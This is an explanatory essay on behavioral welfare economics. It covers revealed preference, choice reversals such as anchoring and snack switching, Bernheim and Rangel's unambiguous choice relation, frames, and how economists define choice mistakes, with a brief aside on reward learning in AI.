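# Learning human preferences from observed choices in welfare analysis

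## Why a choice may not show what is good for the person who makes it

Welfare economics is the study of whether a change, such as a new tax or pension rule, leaves people better or worse off. Its standard method is to look at what people choose. If a person picks one option when she could have had another, economists infer that she prefers the one she picked and count it as better for her. Paul Samuelson introduced this inference from choice to preference, called revealed preference, in 1938, when economists had no reliable way to measure the satisfaction people get from what they buy.

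Bernheim (2016) illustrates the standard approach with a woman called Norma, who will eat a salad instead of a sandwich if the government adopts some policy. People could argue for a long time about whether this makes her better off, so economists instead ask whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich, which evidence can answer. If she would, they conclude that the policy is good for her.

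The swap works only if Norma's choices are consistent with one another. Behavioral economists, who apply findings from psychology to economics, have collected many cases in which people's choices are inconsistent.

### What consistent choices look like

A menu is the set of options available in one decision. A choice function c gives the single option c(A) that a person would pick from each menu A she might face. Here are the choice functions over three lunches for Norma and for Karl, whose choices are less orderly.

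| Menu | Norma picks | Karl picks |
|---|---|---|
| salad, sandwich, soup | salad | salad |
| salad, sandwich | salad | sandwich |
| salad, soup | salad | salad |
| sandwich, soup | sandwich | sandwich |

Norma satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference. For people who pick exactly one option from each menu, the axiom says that if you choose x when y is available, you never choose y when x is available. Karl violates it. He chooses the salad over the sandwich when all three lunches are on offer, but the sandwich over the salad once the soup is gone. Inferring his preferences from these choices would mean ranking each above the other.

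Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state the condition in another form, which is equivalent when the person picks one option from each menu: if the option chosen from a large menu B is also on a smaller menu A taken from B, the person chooses it from A as well. If a choice function covers every menu that can be formed from a finite set of options, it meets this condition exactly when the person always picks the highest available option in some fixed ranking. Norma's ranking is salad, sandwich, soup. The condition also rules out cycles. Someone who chose salad over sandwich, sandwich over soup and soup over salad would contradict one of those choices whatever she picked from the full menu.

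No ranking reproduces Karl's choices, and Rubinstein and Salant point out that what such a person chooses depends on how he is asked. If Karl is offered all three lunches at once, he eats the salad. If he is first asked whether he wants the soup, declines, and then chooses between the other two, he eats the sandwich.

### The premises that join choice to welfare

Consistency alone does not get an economist from choice to welfare. Bernheim lists three premises behind the standard approach:

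1. Each person is the best judge of her own well-being.
2. Coherent and stable preferences govern those judgments.
3. Preferences guide choices: when people choose, they seek to benefit themselves.

He defends the premise about judgment on two grounds. One is the liberal conviction that a person's views about her own life take priority because it is her life. The other is that experience is private, so Norma knows how she feels and everyone else has to guess. Evidence that people misunderstand their options is a problem for the premise. Suppose a red box holds apples and a yellow box holds pears. Norma looked inside both some time ago, but she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. She likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets pears, the fruit she likes least.

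Bernheim argues that Norma judges fruit well but boxes badly. He calls her view of the fruit a direct judgment, because she cares about the fruit for its own sake, and her view of the boxes an indirect judgment, because they are a means to the fruit. He claims that behavioral economics has discredited some indirect judgments but no direct ones. This claim is strong partly because of how he classifies cases. If a critic complains that Norma likes sweets too much, Bernheim will usually attribute the complaint to a misunderstanding of what sweets do to her. Otherwise, he attributes it to a difference of opinion about the good life, which no experiment could settle. He concedes that if faulty reasoning tainted every indirect judgment, deferring to people would be useless in practice and some form of paternalism would be unavoidable, but he replies that the research has found problems in limited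 domains.

The premise that people have coherent, stable preferences is harder to defend. A person with such preferences would choose the same thing from the same menu however it was presented. A frame is a feature of the choice situation, such as a default or the order of a list, that can change the choice although the analyst does not count it as part of the options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call it an ancillary condition. A choice reversal occurs when the same person chooses differently from the same menu under different frames. In their notation, C(X, d′) ≠ C(X, d″), where X is the menu, d′ and d″ are two frames, and C gives what the person chooses.

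The analyst has to decide which details of a situation belong to the option and which belong to the frame, meaning the circumstances in which the choice is made. If every detail were part of the option, each option would come up only once, so no two choices could conflict and none could guide anyone. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner takes over the decision and asking which details would stay the same. A red car stays red when someone else picks it, so color belongs to the option. They treat the time of choice as part of the frame because the planner would decide at a different time. They treat hunger as part of the option because it changes what eating the food is like.

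### Prices that follow a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MIT business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, because a random device determined which of the two would decide a sale. The rules gave students no reason to misstate the most they would pay.

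The digits carry no information about wine or keyboards, yet students with numbers above the median stated values 57 to 107 percent higher than the others did. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. For the rarer, highly rated wine, the averages were about $38 and $12. More than 95 percent of the students still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rarer wine above the other one, so they agreed on the order of the goods even though their dollar amounts varied with an arbitrary number, which psychologists call an anchor.

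This compares different people, since no student in that classroom priced the keyboard twice, with a different number each time. But the digits have no plausible connection with tastes, so many students would probably have answered differently with another number. At a price of $35, a student with the top group's average valuation would buy the keyboard, and one with the bottom group's average would not.

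Ariely and colleagues ran further experiments to rule out the possibility that the students had settled on the nearest figure because they had little idea what a keyboard was worth to them. This time they used something people could sample in full beforehand, an unpleasant high-pitched noise over headphones. They asked some of 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had asked for less heard the sound and was paid that price, so participants did best by answering honestly. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. The gap remained after nine rounds of listening and pricing, though both groups sensibly demanded more for longer sounds.

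When the stakes were ten times as large and social security digits again served as the anchor, participants with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with high numbers asked for $5.76. In an auction, bids within each group of traders converged, but the level they converged toward still depended on the group's initial anchor.

Ariely and colleagues conclude that demand curves estimated from market data need not reveal true preferences in any sense that matters for welfare. The samples are small and come from one university, so the size of the anchoring effect may not carry over to ordinary shoppers. One of their results also narrows the conclusion. When participants ranked the noise among everyday nuisances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk has gone off, the anchor had no detectable effect on its rank. The anchor seems to have changed the price participants put on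 the noise, but not how much they disliked it. This is still a problem for economists who want to measure welfare in dollars.

### Fruit for next week, chocolate for now

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked the same people to choose a snack twice, a week apart. They first asked employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam to order a free snack for a stated time the following week. The options were healthy (apples and bananas) or unhealthy (chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts). The researchers returned at the stated time and, without mentioning the order, asked what each person wanted right now. They analyzed 200 people in four groups of 50, one for each combination of being hungry (late afternoon) or satisfied (just after lunch) when ordering and when eating.

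People's hunger when they ordered a snack affected what they chose, although it could not affect how the snack would taste a week later. Among those ordering a snack to eat just after lunch, 44 percent of people who were hungry when they ordered chose something unhealthy, compared with 26 percent of those who had just eaten.

The larger reversal occurred between ordering a snack and receiving it a week later. Of the roughly one hundred people who had ordered fruit, about seven in ten took an unhealthy snack instead. Of the hundred or so who had ordered an unhealthy snack, about one in twenty switched to fruit. Changes in mood or taste over the week would have moved people in both directions. The clearest evidence comes from people who had just eaten on both occasions, because their appetite was about the same each time. The share of them choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 percent when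 they ordered to about 70 percent a week later.

Read and van Leeuwen use a model in which people give extra weight to the present to explain why someone might choose fruit in advance but a more tempting option on the spot. In their numerical example, the fruit gives 25 units of satisfaction immediately and 200 later, while the tempting option gives 100 immediately and 100 later. The person counts any satisfaction that isn't immediate at half its value. When she chooses on the spot, she values the fruit at 25 + 100 = 125 and the tempting option at 100 + 50 = 150, so she picks the tempting one. When she chooses between the same options ahead of time, all the satisfaction is delayed, so she values the fruit at 112.5 and the tempting option at 100, and orders the fruit.

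Read and van Leeuwen doubt that people simply failed to foresee what they would want, because someone who orders food just after lunch, to eat just after lunch on a later day, can use her current appetite as a guide. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, since both require restraint of their future selves but not of themselves today.

The snack orders also cast doubt on the premise that people choose what benefits them, because it is hard to see how both the order and the switch could be best for the same person. Choices can also mislead about well-being even when they are consistent. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and always picks the one on top without reading either. They also imagine a person who, because of some mental fault, reliably picks whatever makes him least happy.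 His choices pass the weak axiom, but an economist who used them as a guide to his welfare would rank his options in reverse. These thought experiments show that choices can pass the axiom without reflecting good judgment, but not how often this happens.

### Two readings of the standard approach

Economists justify relying on choice in two ways. The first, which might be called the evidential reading, is that people have underlying preferences, their welfare consists in satisfying them, and their choices are evidence of those preferences. Dalton and Ghosal describe the standard practice this way, saying that economists treat the preferences a person's choices reveal as identical to those that represent the person's best interests.

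On the deference reading, saying that the salad is better for Norma means only that she would choose it over the sandwich, and a planner should follow her choice because it is hers. Bernheim and Rangel adopt this reading in their 2008 paper. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) gives several reasons for it: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may make for better government, or a person's choice may deserve respect in itself. The first reason relies on the evidential reading, because it treats choices as a sign of something else, the person's well-being.

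When a person's choices are consistent, the disagreement doesn't affect what the planner does. Norma's ranking of salad, sandwich and soup is her preference on the evidential reading and a summary of her behavior on the deference reading, and the planner serves the salad either way. But the evidential economist also assumes that Norma's well-being depends only on what she gets. Bernheim describes a man who always splits a prize equally with a partner because keeping it all would make him feel guilty. He might be happiest if somebody else imposed the unequal split and spared him the guilt. Asking him to choose whether someone else should impose it would not reveal this, because he would feel responsible for that choice too.

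The two readings differ on the Amsterdam snacks. An evidential economist has to say whether the fruit order or the later switch expresses what the person really wants, which requires a theory of how preferences turn into choices. One theory holds that people see their interests clearly at a distance but lose sight of those interests when the chocolate is in front of them. Another holds that people are too cerebral when they plan ahead and properly appreciate a pleasure only in the moment. Both theories fit the data, but they lead to opposite advice. Bernheim and Rangel observe that, in such conflicts, the pattern of choices is not enough to determine which theory is right.

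An economist who defers to choice needs no such theory, but he does need a rule for choices that conflict. Bernheim and Rangel propose the unambiguous choice relation, which counts x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This rule leaves fruit and chocolate unranked for anyone who switched between them. It also doesn't settle whether a student who would pay $16 for a keyboard when prompted with one number and $56 when prompted with another gains by buying it at $35. These gaps at least reflect real conflicts in the evidence. Norma's yellow box is a worse problem, because a planner who deferred to every choice would give her the pears. The economist must therefore also set some choices aside, and he needs a reason for doing so.

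By 2016 Bernheim had moved away from some of his earlier positions. He now argues for deferring to a person's choice because of the judgment behind it, provided that she understood her options. He also doubts that "true preferences" exist, and suspects that people construct their preferences when they have to make a decision.

Engineers who train AI systems on human behavior have to make the same inference. A reward function gives outcomes a numerical score, which training pushes an AI system to raise. In reward learning, engineers estimate this function from people's actions, comparisons, ratings or clicks, and use the score as an estimate of those people's utility. An engineer who used the Amsterdam records for this would have to make an assumption about which of the two choices reflects the person's utility.

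## Comparing options by choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation requires no assumption about why a person chooses as she does. Her choices may come from a stable preference, a habit or a rule of thumb. The analyst needs only a record of what she chose in each situation, or a reliable prediction of what she would choose.

### From situations to relations

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalized choice situation (X, d), where X is the menu and d is the frame. A dinner menu with the fish listed first is one situation, and the same menu with the steak listed first is another. The choice correspondence C assigns to each situation the set C(X, d) of options the person would be willing to choose. This set can contain both the fish and the steak if she is willing to take either.

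The analyst also needs a welfare-relevant domain, the set of situations in which choices count as guidance about welfare. Bernheim and Rangel take this domain as given while they build their relations. They assume that every finite menu of options occurs in the domain under at least one frame, and that the person is willing to choose something in every situation, though "take nothing" can be one of the options.

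In standard theory, x beats y if the person takes x and not y when nothing else is on offer. If her choices are consistent, larger menus give the same answer. If they are not, the analyst has to decide how to use the larger menus, and several definitions that used to agree come apart. Each of the following looks at every situation in the domain where x and y are both available:

- x R′ y means that she is willing to choose y only when she is also willing to choose x.
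- x P′ y means that x R′ y holds but y R′ x does not, so there is at least one situation in which she would take x and not y.
- x P* y, the unambiguous choice relation, means that she is never willing to choose y.
- x R* y means that y P* x does not hold, so there is at least one situation in which she is willing to choose x.

P* is the hardest of these relations to satisfy. If x P* y holds, so do x P′ y, x R′ y and x R* y. R* is easy enough to satisfy that it compares every pair, often in both directions. If someone chooses tea over coffee in one frame and coffee over tea in another, both "tea R* coffee" and "coffee R* tea" hold. Bernheim and Rangel write this as tea I* coffee. I* resembles the symbol for indifference, but the person may care a great deal about which drink she gets each time.

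If the person always chooses exactly one option, P′ and P* are the same relation. If her choices are also consistent, P* is ordinary revealed preference, so it recovers Norma's ranking of salad, sandwich and soup from her lunches. For Karl, who had no ranking, P* gives a partial one. He never eats the soup when anything else is available, so P* ranks both the salad and the sandwich above it. It leaves the salad and the sandwich unranked, because he takes the salad from the full menu but the sandwich when only those two are available.

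### Four menus and a missing observation

Bernheim and Rangel work through a harder case, with three options and no frames:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

Options a and b appear together on two menus, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The person takes a both times, so a P* b. Options b and c appear together on {b, c} and {a, b, c}. She takes b from the first and a from the second, but never c, so b P* c. She takes c from {a, c} but a from {a, b, c}, so P* does not rank a and c.

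P* therefore puts a above b and b above c, but not a above c, so it is not transitive. Adding a above c to make it transitive would mean treating the person's choice of c from {a, c} as a mistake, and nothing in the data suggests that it was.

The analyst can still say which options are best on each menu. Bernheim and Rangel call an option a weak individual welfare optimum if nothing else on the menu beats it according to P*. Only a qualifies on {a, b, c}. Both options qualify on {a, c}, although she takes only c.

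Suppose nobody knows what she would choose from the full menu. The other three choices put a above b, b above c and c above a, so every option loses to another and a planner choosing for her would have no defensible pick. Observing her choice from the full menu removes the problem, whatever she chooses. Choosing a cancels "c above a", choosing b cancels "a above b", and choosing c cancels "b above c".

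This is why Bernheim and Rangel assume that the domain contains every finite menu. But ten options make 1,013 menus with at least two items, even without varying the frame. That is too many questions for a survey, so the analyst has to use a model to predict most of the choices. The model does not have to explain the person's motives, but the welfare conclusions are only as reliable as its predictions.

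### Why the relation works in general

The reasoning about the full menu extends to any number of options. Suppose x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on up to xₙ, and that xₙ P* x₁. Put all n options on one menu. The person won't choose x₂ because x₁ is there, and she won't choose x₃ because x₂ is there. Every other option is ruled out the same way, including x₁, because xₙ is there. She therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she is always willing to choose something. So P* has no cycles, and every finite menu has at least one option that nothing else on it beats.

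Bernheim and Rangel prove a slightly stronger result. The argument also rules out circles in which only one link is P* and the others are R′, because if she won't take x₂, and would take x₃ only when she would also take x₂, then she won't take x₃ either. A planner who reads R′ as "no worse than" and P* as "better than" will therefore never approve a series of exchanges as an improvement if it leads back to the starting point. Economists call someone who can be led around such a circle a money pump, because he could be charged a fee each time around.

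P′, however, can contain cycles. If the fourth row of the table is changed so that the person is willing to choose any of the three options from the full menu, then a P′ b, b P′ c and c P′ a. P* ranks none of these pairs, because she is now willing to choose each option when the others are available.

P* also never contradicts a choice in the domain. If she would choose y from a menu in some situation in the domain, then no x on that menu can satisfy x P* y, because x P* y requires that she never choose y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel describe this as a libertarian principle. It implies that no policy can improve on a choice the analyst has admitted as evidence, so anyone who wants to say that a person chose badly must first argue for leaving that choice out of the domain.

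Many other rules also never overrule a choice, including the rule that ranks nothing. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* is the most discerning of them, meaning that it ranks every pair that any such rule ranks. If some rule Q puts x above y and P* does not, then there is a situation in which x is available and the person is willing to choose y. Q implies that she could have done better, so it overrules her. In the four-menu case, putting a above c would overrule her choice from {a, c}, and putting c above a would overrule her choice from {a, b, c}. A complete ranking of the three options therefore requires rejecting at least one of her choices.

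This result supports P* only if the analyst agrees that a welfare rule should never overrule a choice in the domain. One could instead want a rule that never endorses an option the person wouldn't choose. P* doesn't meet that requirement, since it counts a as an optimum on {a, c}. Bernheim and Rangel answer with an example loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for her when she faces thirty jars, because that is what she chooses, or strawberry may be best, because she prefers it to each alternative when the decision is simple. Her choices are compatible with both views, and P* keeps both options. Bernheim and Rangel add that often no rule meets the alternative requirement.

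A planner needs a relation between options because he often has to compare two imperfect outcomes, such as the second-best and third-best pension plans on a list. It would be simpler to call an option best whenever the person would choose it from the menu in some frame, but knowing which plan she would pick from the whole list doesn't tell him whether moving her from one of these two plans to the other would help.

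### When every frame has a veto

In some cases P* is equivalent to the Pareto criterion, which economists normally apply to groups of separate people. Suppose that every frame can occur with every menu, and that within any one frame d the person chooses as if she were maximizing a utility function u_d. She is then like a group with one member for each frame, and P* ranks one option above another when every member prefers it. Economists had already used this idea for people whose plans change over time, treating the person as a series of "selves" and calling a change an improvement if it makes every self better off.

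Bernheim and Rangel prove that under these conditions P* matches the committee's unanimous verdict, meaning that x P* y holds exactly when u_d(x) is greater than u_d(y) for every frame d. If x scores higher in every frame, she never takes y when x is available. Conversely, if x P* y holds, she rejects y in every frame when the menu contains only x and y, so x must score higher in every frame. This second step assumes that every frame can occur with every menu, because otherwise some frame might never occur with the menu of just x and y. By the same reasoning, P′ matches the weaker form of the criterion, in which at least one self gains and none loses.

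The committee is only a convenient description of a pattern of choices, and using it doesn't require believing that a person has several selves. It can't be used for people who overweight the present, because the time of choice is then part of the frame and nobody can decide next month what to eat today.

It does fit the shoppers whose valuations followed their social security digits, at least if one accepts that they chose consistently for any fixed anchor. Bernheim and Rangel give such a consumer the utility function u(y) + d·v(z), where y and z are amounts of two goods and the anchor d can lie anywhere between a low value and a high one. A higher anchor makes z seem more valuable. The difference in utility between any two bundles is linear in d, so a bundle that gives higher utility at both ends of the range also does so everywhere in between. The analyst therefore only has to check the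 lowest and highest anchors.

As a made-up example, suppose y is dollars, z is glasses of wine, u and v are both square root functions, and the anchor ranges from 1 to 3. The table compares each of three bundles with a starting point of $16 and 4 glasses.

| Bundle | Utility at d = 1 | Utility at d = 3 | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 and 4 glasses | 6 | 10 | |
| $4 and 25 glasses | 7 | 17 | better |
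| $4 and 9 glasses | 5 | 11 | unranked |
| $25 and no wine | 5 | 5 | worse |

If this consumer has $20 and wine costs $1 a glass, she buys 10 glasses under the lowest anchor and 18 under the highest. Under P*, every amount from 10 to 18 glasses is optimal, and nothing else she could buy is. If anchors influenced her less, the range would be narrower, and with no influence it would shrink to the single best purchase of standard theory.

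Unanimity lets any single frame rule out a ranking. A choice made by someone whose digits end in 99 counts as much as any other, though few people would defend the influence of those digits as good guidance. Adding situations to the domain can remove pairs from P* but never add them. If an analyst admitted every situation that could influence a person, almost nothing might remain in P*, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that choice could then become nearly useless as a guide.

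### What a single relation leaves out

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a similar framework in *(A, f)*. Their extended choice function c(A, f) gives the one option a person picks from menu A under frame f. The frame might be a default, the order of a list, the number of advertisements for each product or the time available to decide.

They imagine an observer who sees what the person picks from each menu but not the frame she is in. Over time he collects, for each menu, all the options she picks under one frame or another. When would these collections look like the work of somebody with a single, transitive relation, who might pick any option that nothing else on the menu beats? With no restriction on how frames affect her, the collections could look like almost anything. Salant and Rubinstein find that two conditions are enough:

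1. Each frame brings one ranking to mind, and she picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. They call this a Salient Consideration function.
2. If she picks x from menu A in some frame and from menu B in some frame, there is also a frame in which she picks x from the two menus combined. They call this property γ-extended.

Conversely, if the collections fit a single transitive relation, a person who meets both conditions could have produced them.

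An example shows what the second condition adds. Suppose someone ranks x above y above z, and picks the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. She picks y from {x, y} in a bad mood and from {y, z} in a good mood, but never from {x, y, z}, where she picks x in a good mood and z in a bad one. The first condition holds because each mood supplies a ranking, but no single relation can explain her choices. She might pick either option from any pair, so the relation would have to leave every pair unranked, and then it couldn't exclude y from the menu of three.

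A stronger version of the second condition produces a relation that ranks every pair, with ties allowed. It requires that if she picks x from menu A in one frame and y from menu B in another, and y was also on A, then there is a frame in which she picks x from the two menus combined.

The resulting relation puts x above y if she picks x from the two-item menu {x, y} in every frame. P* also depends on choices from larger menus, so it doesn't need these conditions. In the four-menu case, looking only at pairs would bring back the cycle, with a above b, b above c and c above a. The two relations agree if each frame supplies a ranking and can occur with every menu.

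Salant and Rubinstein doubt that choice can be equated with well-being, and they are less interested than Bernheim and Rangel in using such a relation to measure welfare. Several of their examples show that a relation can describe choices perfectly and still lose much of the information about preferences. In one, a consumer multiplies her liking for each product by the number of advertisements she has seen for it and picks the product with the highest score. Any product can win with enough advertising, so an observer who ignores the advertising learns nothing about what she likes.

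In another, a person considers only the first n options in order of how readily they come to her attention, then picks the one she likes best. A traveler booking this way picks hotel a over hotel b for every n only if a is both more prominent and more to her taste, so P* can rank only such pairs. P* does not distinguish prominence from taste. An analyst who could see n could separate them by offering her two hotels, because her choice shows which is more prominent when she looks at only one and which she prefers when she looks at both. But he would need to know how she makes decisions, and P* was designed to avoid relying on such knowledge.

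### Where the option ends and the frame begins

An analyst can create or remove conflicts by changing what counts as a frame. Salant and Rubinstein warn against using the notation carelessly. A matchmaker who chooses a husband from the same set of men for two different women may pick a different man for each. Writing the woman as the frame f would wrongly treat her as a distraction from the real merits of the men, because matching a man with one woman is a different outcome from matching him with another.

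Bernheim and Rangel's delegation test, in which a planner takes over the decision, is based on the argument that a planner can use a person's choices only if he can offer her the options she chose from. Suppose she would choose x over y at the time of consumption, but y over x if she chose a day earlier. Writing the time and the chooser into the options would remove the conflict, because "x chosen by her today" and "x chosen by her yesterday" would be different options. But the planner can offer her only "x chosen by the planner", which has never been on any of her menus, so he could no longer learn anything from her choices.

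The planner might describe each option by when it is chosen but not by who chooses it. He would then copy whatever she would choose at the moment he acts, giving her y if he decides a day ahead and x if he decides on the day. Bernheim and Rangel observe that no research on changing preferences over time adopts this standard, and explain that choosing at a given moment has a different significance when someone else does it. To be guided by her choices, the planner therefore has to treat the time of choice as a frame and accept that her choices conflict.

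This is a good argument for someone who has already decided to learn about welfare from choices, but it does not show that the features classed as part of the frame have no effect on how well a person's life goes. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may classify features differently. They say that their method works with any classification and helps to identify where analysts disagree.

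Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, argue that some frames matter for welfare because people's own actions produce them. They use the word broadly, to include moods, aspirations, reference points and other psychological states. Their most telling example treats a person's health as the frame and asks whether she should smoke. The numbers are her well-being in each combination:

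| | Good health | Poor health |
|---|---|---|
| Not smoking | 1 | −1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 0 |

Whatever her health, she is one point better off if she smokes. If she takes her health as given, she will therefore always smoke, and P* will rank smoking above not smoking. But smoking leads to poor health and not smoking leads to good health, so the only outcomes that can last are smoking in poor health, worth 0, and not smoking in good health, worth 1. By her own scores, she would be better off not smoking, the reverse of what P* implies.

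Dalton and Ghosal also work out when this can't happen. If frames lie outside the person's control, P* never contradicts her own ranking of actions within a frame. If her actions determine the frame, it is enough that whenever she prefers one action to another, taking into account the frame each leads to, the first is also at least as good as the second in the frame the first leads to. The smoker fails this condition because she prefers not smoking in good health to smoking in poor health, but would rather smoke as long as her health is good.

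Bernheim and Rangel could reply that health isn't a frame. It would stay with her if a planner took over the decision, so by the delegation test it is part of the option, as hunger is. But even then, her options become "smoke and end up in poor health" and "don't smoke and stay well", and she still smokes every time because she overlooks the connection. P* can't be used to detect a mistake that a person makes in every situation the analyst has admitted, because it never contradicts her choices, even those that her ignorance explains. The analyst would have to exclude those choices from the domain, and P* gives him no reason to do so.

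Dalton and Ghosal's verdict depends on comparing the smoker's well-being in good health with her well-being in poor health. Her choices within each state of health don't reveal that comparison, so they assume numbers for her well-being. They acknowledge that an outside observer can't directly see the link from actions to frames or infer it from her behavior, and suggest that neuroscience and psychology might help.

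### When choosing is part of the outcome

The delegation test assumes that whatever matters to a person about an option will still be there when somebody else chooses it. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) studies cases where this is false, such as the man who splits a prize equally to avoid feeling guilty. His guilt is part of his experience, which suggests that it belongs to the option. But it vanishes when a planner decides, which suggests that it belongs to the frame, so the test is inconclusive. P* would rank the equal split above keeping everything because he always chooses it. That ranking is correct for the options he picks himself, but it may be wrong for the options a planner could give him.

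They call this the Non-Comparability Problem and show how it arises mathematically. Let U(X, x) be the person's well-being when he chooses x from menu X, so that the menu itself can affect how he feels. His choice from X reveals that U is higher for the chosen option than for the others on that menu. Adding to U any amount W(X) that depends only on the menu changes U equally for every option on it, so his choices stay the same. But W can raise or lower his well-being under one menu relative to another by any amount. His choices therefore can't show whether he is better off when a planner changes the menu.

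Letting the guilty man choose between menus doesn't solve the problem, because he would feel responsible for that choice too. Researchers have used such choices to measure how unpleasant a decision is, for example by offering people money to avoid a decision about sharing and recording the amount they would accept. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding further stages, with choices between menus of menus, helps only if one assumes that feelings about choosing stop mattering at some stage, and data from those stages can't test that assumption.

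To solve this, they ask people about their feelings as well as observing their choices. In an online experiment that 2,800 people completed in 2021, participants divided small sums with a partner. In each of seven decisions, they chose between a less equal split, such as $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner, and a more equal one, such as $2 each. In other rounds, a computer assigned them the same splits. After each round, they rated their guilt, pride, sense of fairness, financial satisfaction and other feelings on five-point scales. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feeling, then applied those weights to the feelings participants reported when the computer decided.

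Participants were better off with a given split when the computer assigned it than when they chose it themselves, by an average of $1.03 for the less equal splits and $0.37 for the more equal ones. Across all participants and both kinds of split, the advantage of the more equal option was $0.80 larger when people chose for themselves than when the computer chose for them. A planner who relied on their choices would overestimate how much they personally gained from equality, leaving aside any benefit to their partners.

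Part of this may be because participants in the main version of the computer rounds saw only the split they received, not the alternative. When a separate group also saw the split the computer had rejected, the gain from having the computer choose the more equal split fell to $0.17, which was not distinguishable from zero. The gain for the less equal split remained large, at $0.76. This fits the idea that people dislike being responsible for an unfair outcome.

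The dollar figures depend on what people say about their feelings and on the assumption that feelings are all that ultimately matters to them. However, weights estimated from a different set of games, in which people could opt out of the sharing decision, accurately predicted choices in the original games. The sums were only a few dollars, but in follow-up surveys people also reported that unpleasant emotions led them to put off important decisions about money, health and careers.

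## Deciding which choices should count

P* is based on every choice in the welfare-relevant domain, so its rankings depend on which choices the analyst includes. Karl takes the salad from the full menu but the sandwich from the two-item menu, so P* leaves them unranked. If the analyst drops the full menu, P* ranks the sandwich above the salad, and dropping the two-item menu instead reverses that ranking.

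Excluding a situation can make P* rank more pairs, but never fewer. A single situation in which the person is willing to choose y when x is available rules out x P* y. Excluding situations can remove such a counterexample but can't create one, so every pair that P* ranked stays ranked in the same direction. Bernheim and Rangel point out that P′ lacks this property. It requires at least one situation in which the person would choose x and not y, and if the analyst excludes the only one, the ranking disappears.

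An analyst who wants a definite answer therefore has an incentive to exclude choices, and Karl's record would support opposite answers depending on which choices the analyst excluded. An analyst can also exclude too many choices. Bernheim and Rangel consider keeping only choices between two options, because people may handle simple decisions better, but in their four-menu example this would bring back the cycle.

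### Defining a mistake without assuming true preferences

The usual reason for excluding a choice is that it was a mistake, which most studies implicitly define as a choice against the person's true preferences. Bernheim objects that this is circular, because economists infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistaken and identify the mistaken choices by comparing them with true preferences. An economist can't tell from Karl's lunches whether he really prefers the salad or the sandwich, and so has to assume one preference before calling the other choice a mistake.

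Yet some mistakes seem undeniable. Bernheim and Rangel describe American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. Many are injured or killed. Bernheim says he would pull such a pedestrian out of the way of a bus, and bets that the man would thank him rather than complain about interference with his preferences. But it is hard to justify calling the step a mistake without assuming we already know what the pedestrian wants. "Obviously stupid" is not an objective standard, and regret isn't enough either, because relying on it favors a person's later view over his earlier one.

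Bernheim proposes that a choice is a mistake when two things are true:

1. The person chose on an understanding of the options, or of what they lead to, that is inconsistent with the information available to her. He calls this characterization failure.
2. The menu contains another option that she would choose instead in a setting where she does not have this misunderstanding.

Norma's boxes show why both are needed. She takes the yellow box because she has forgotten that it holds pears, which is a characterization failure. If she liked pears better than the apples in the red box, her choice would still not be a mistake, because she would have made the right choice for the wrong reason. But she likes apples better, and would take the red box if she looked inside again. A planner should therefore ignore her choice and give her the red box.

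The definition refers to what Norma understood and what she would choose if she understood correctly, and the analyst can investigate both without knowing her true preferences. He also doesn't need a full account of her error. If he knows that she forgot about the pears and would have taken the red box if she had remembered them, he doesn't need to know that she was expecting bananas.

Requiring a different choice also protects people from theories about what they secretly want. Bernheim imagines an economist who learns that Norman never orders salad and proposes that Norman prefers salad but orders other food out of habit. If no one can find a setting in which Norman orders the salad, Bernheim would not accept that he is better off with it. The smoker who overlooks the effect of smoking on her health is different, because an analyst could explain that effect to her and see whether she still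 smokes.

Sunstein (2020), in a paper also called *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that Bernheim's distinction between direct judgments about ends and indirect judgments about means constrains officials much. Norma wants the box for the apple, but she may want the apple because it is a good snack, and the snack because it makes for a better afternoon or a better life. If a good life is the only thing she wants for its own sake, then almost every choice a regulator deals with is a choice of means and could be misguided. This is a fair criticism of the distinction, but it weakens the two-part definition less, because an official who says that Norma is wrong about apples still has to show what she misunderstood and that she would choose differently if she understood it.

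### Evidence of a misunderstanding

An analyst can test whether someone understands a decision by asking factual questions with checkable answers. Before Norma chooses, for example, the analyst could ask her what is in each box. Bernheim also accepts some statements made afterwards. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she forgot about the pears and would otherwise have picked the red box, she has identified both her misunderstanding and the choice she would have made without it. If she says only that she wishes she had picked the other box, her judgment may simply have changed.

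The pedestrian would pass a factual test, since he knows which way the traffic runs. But what he says afterwards, such as "I thought it was safe to cross", suggests that he wasn't using this knowledge when he stepped out. So do the direction he looked and research showing that people often act on semi-automatic habits. To confirm that he would have chosen differently, the analyst can observe what he does at similar crossings when he looks both ways.

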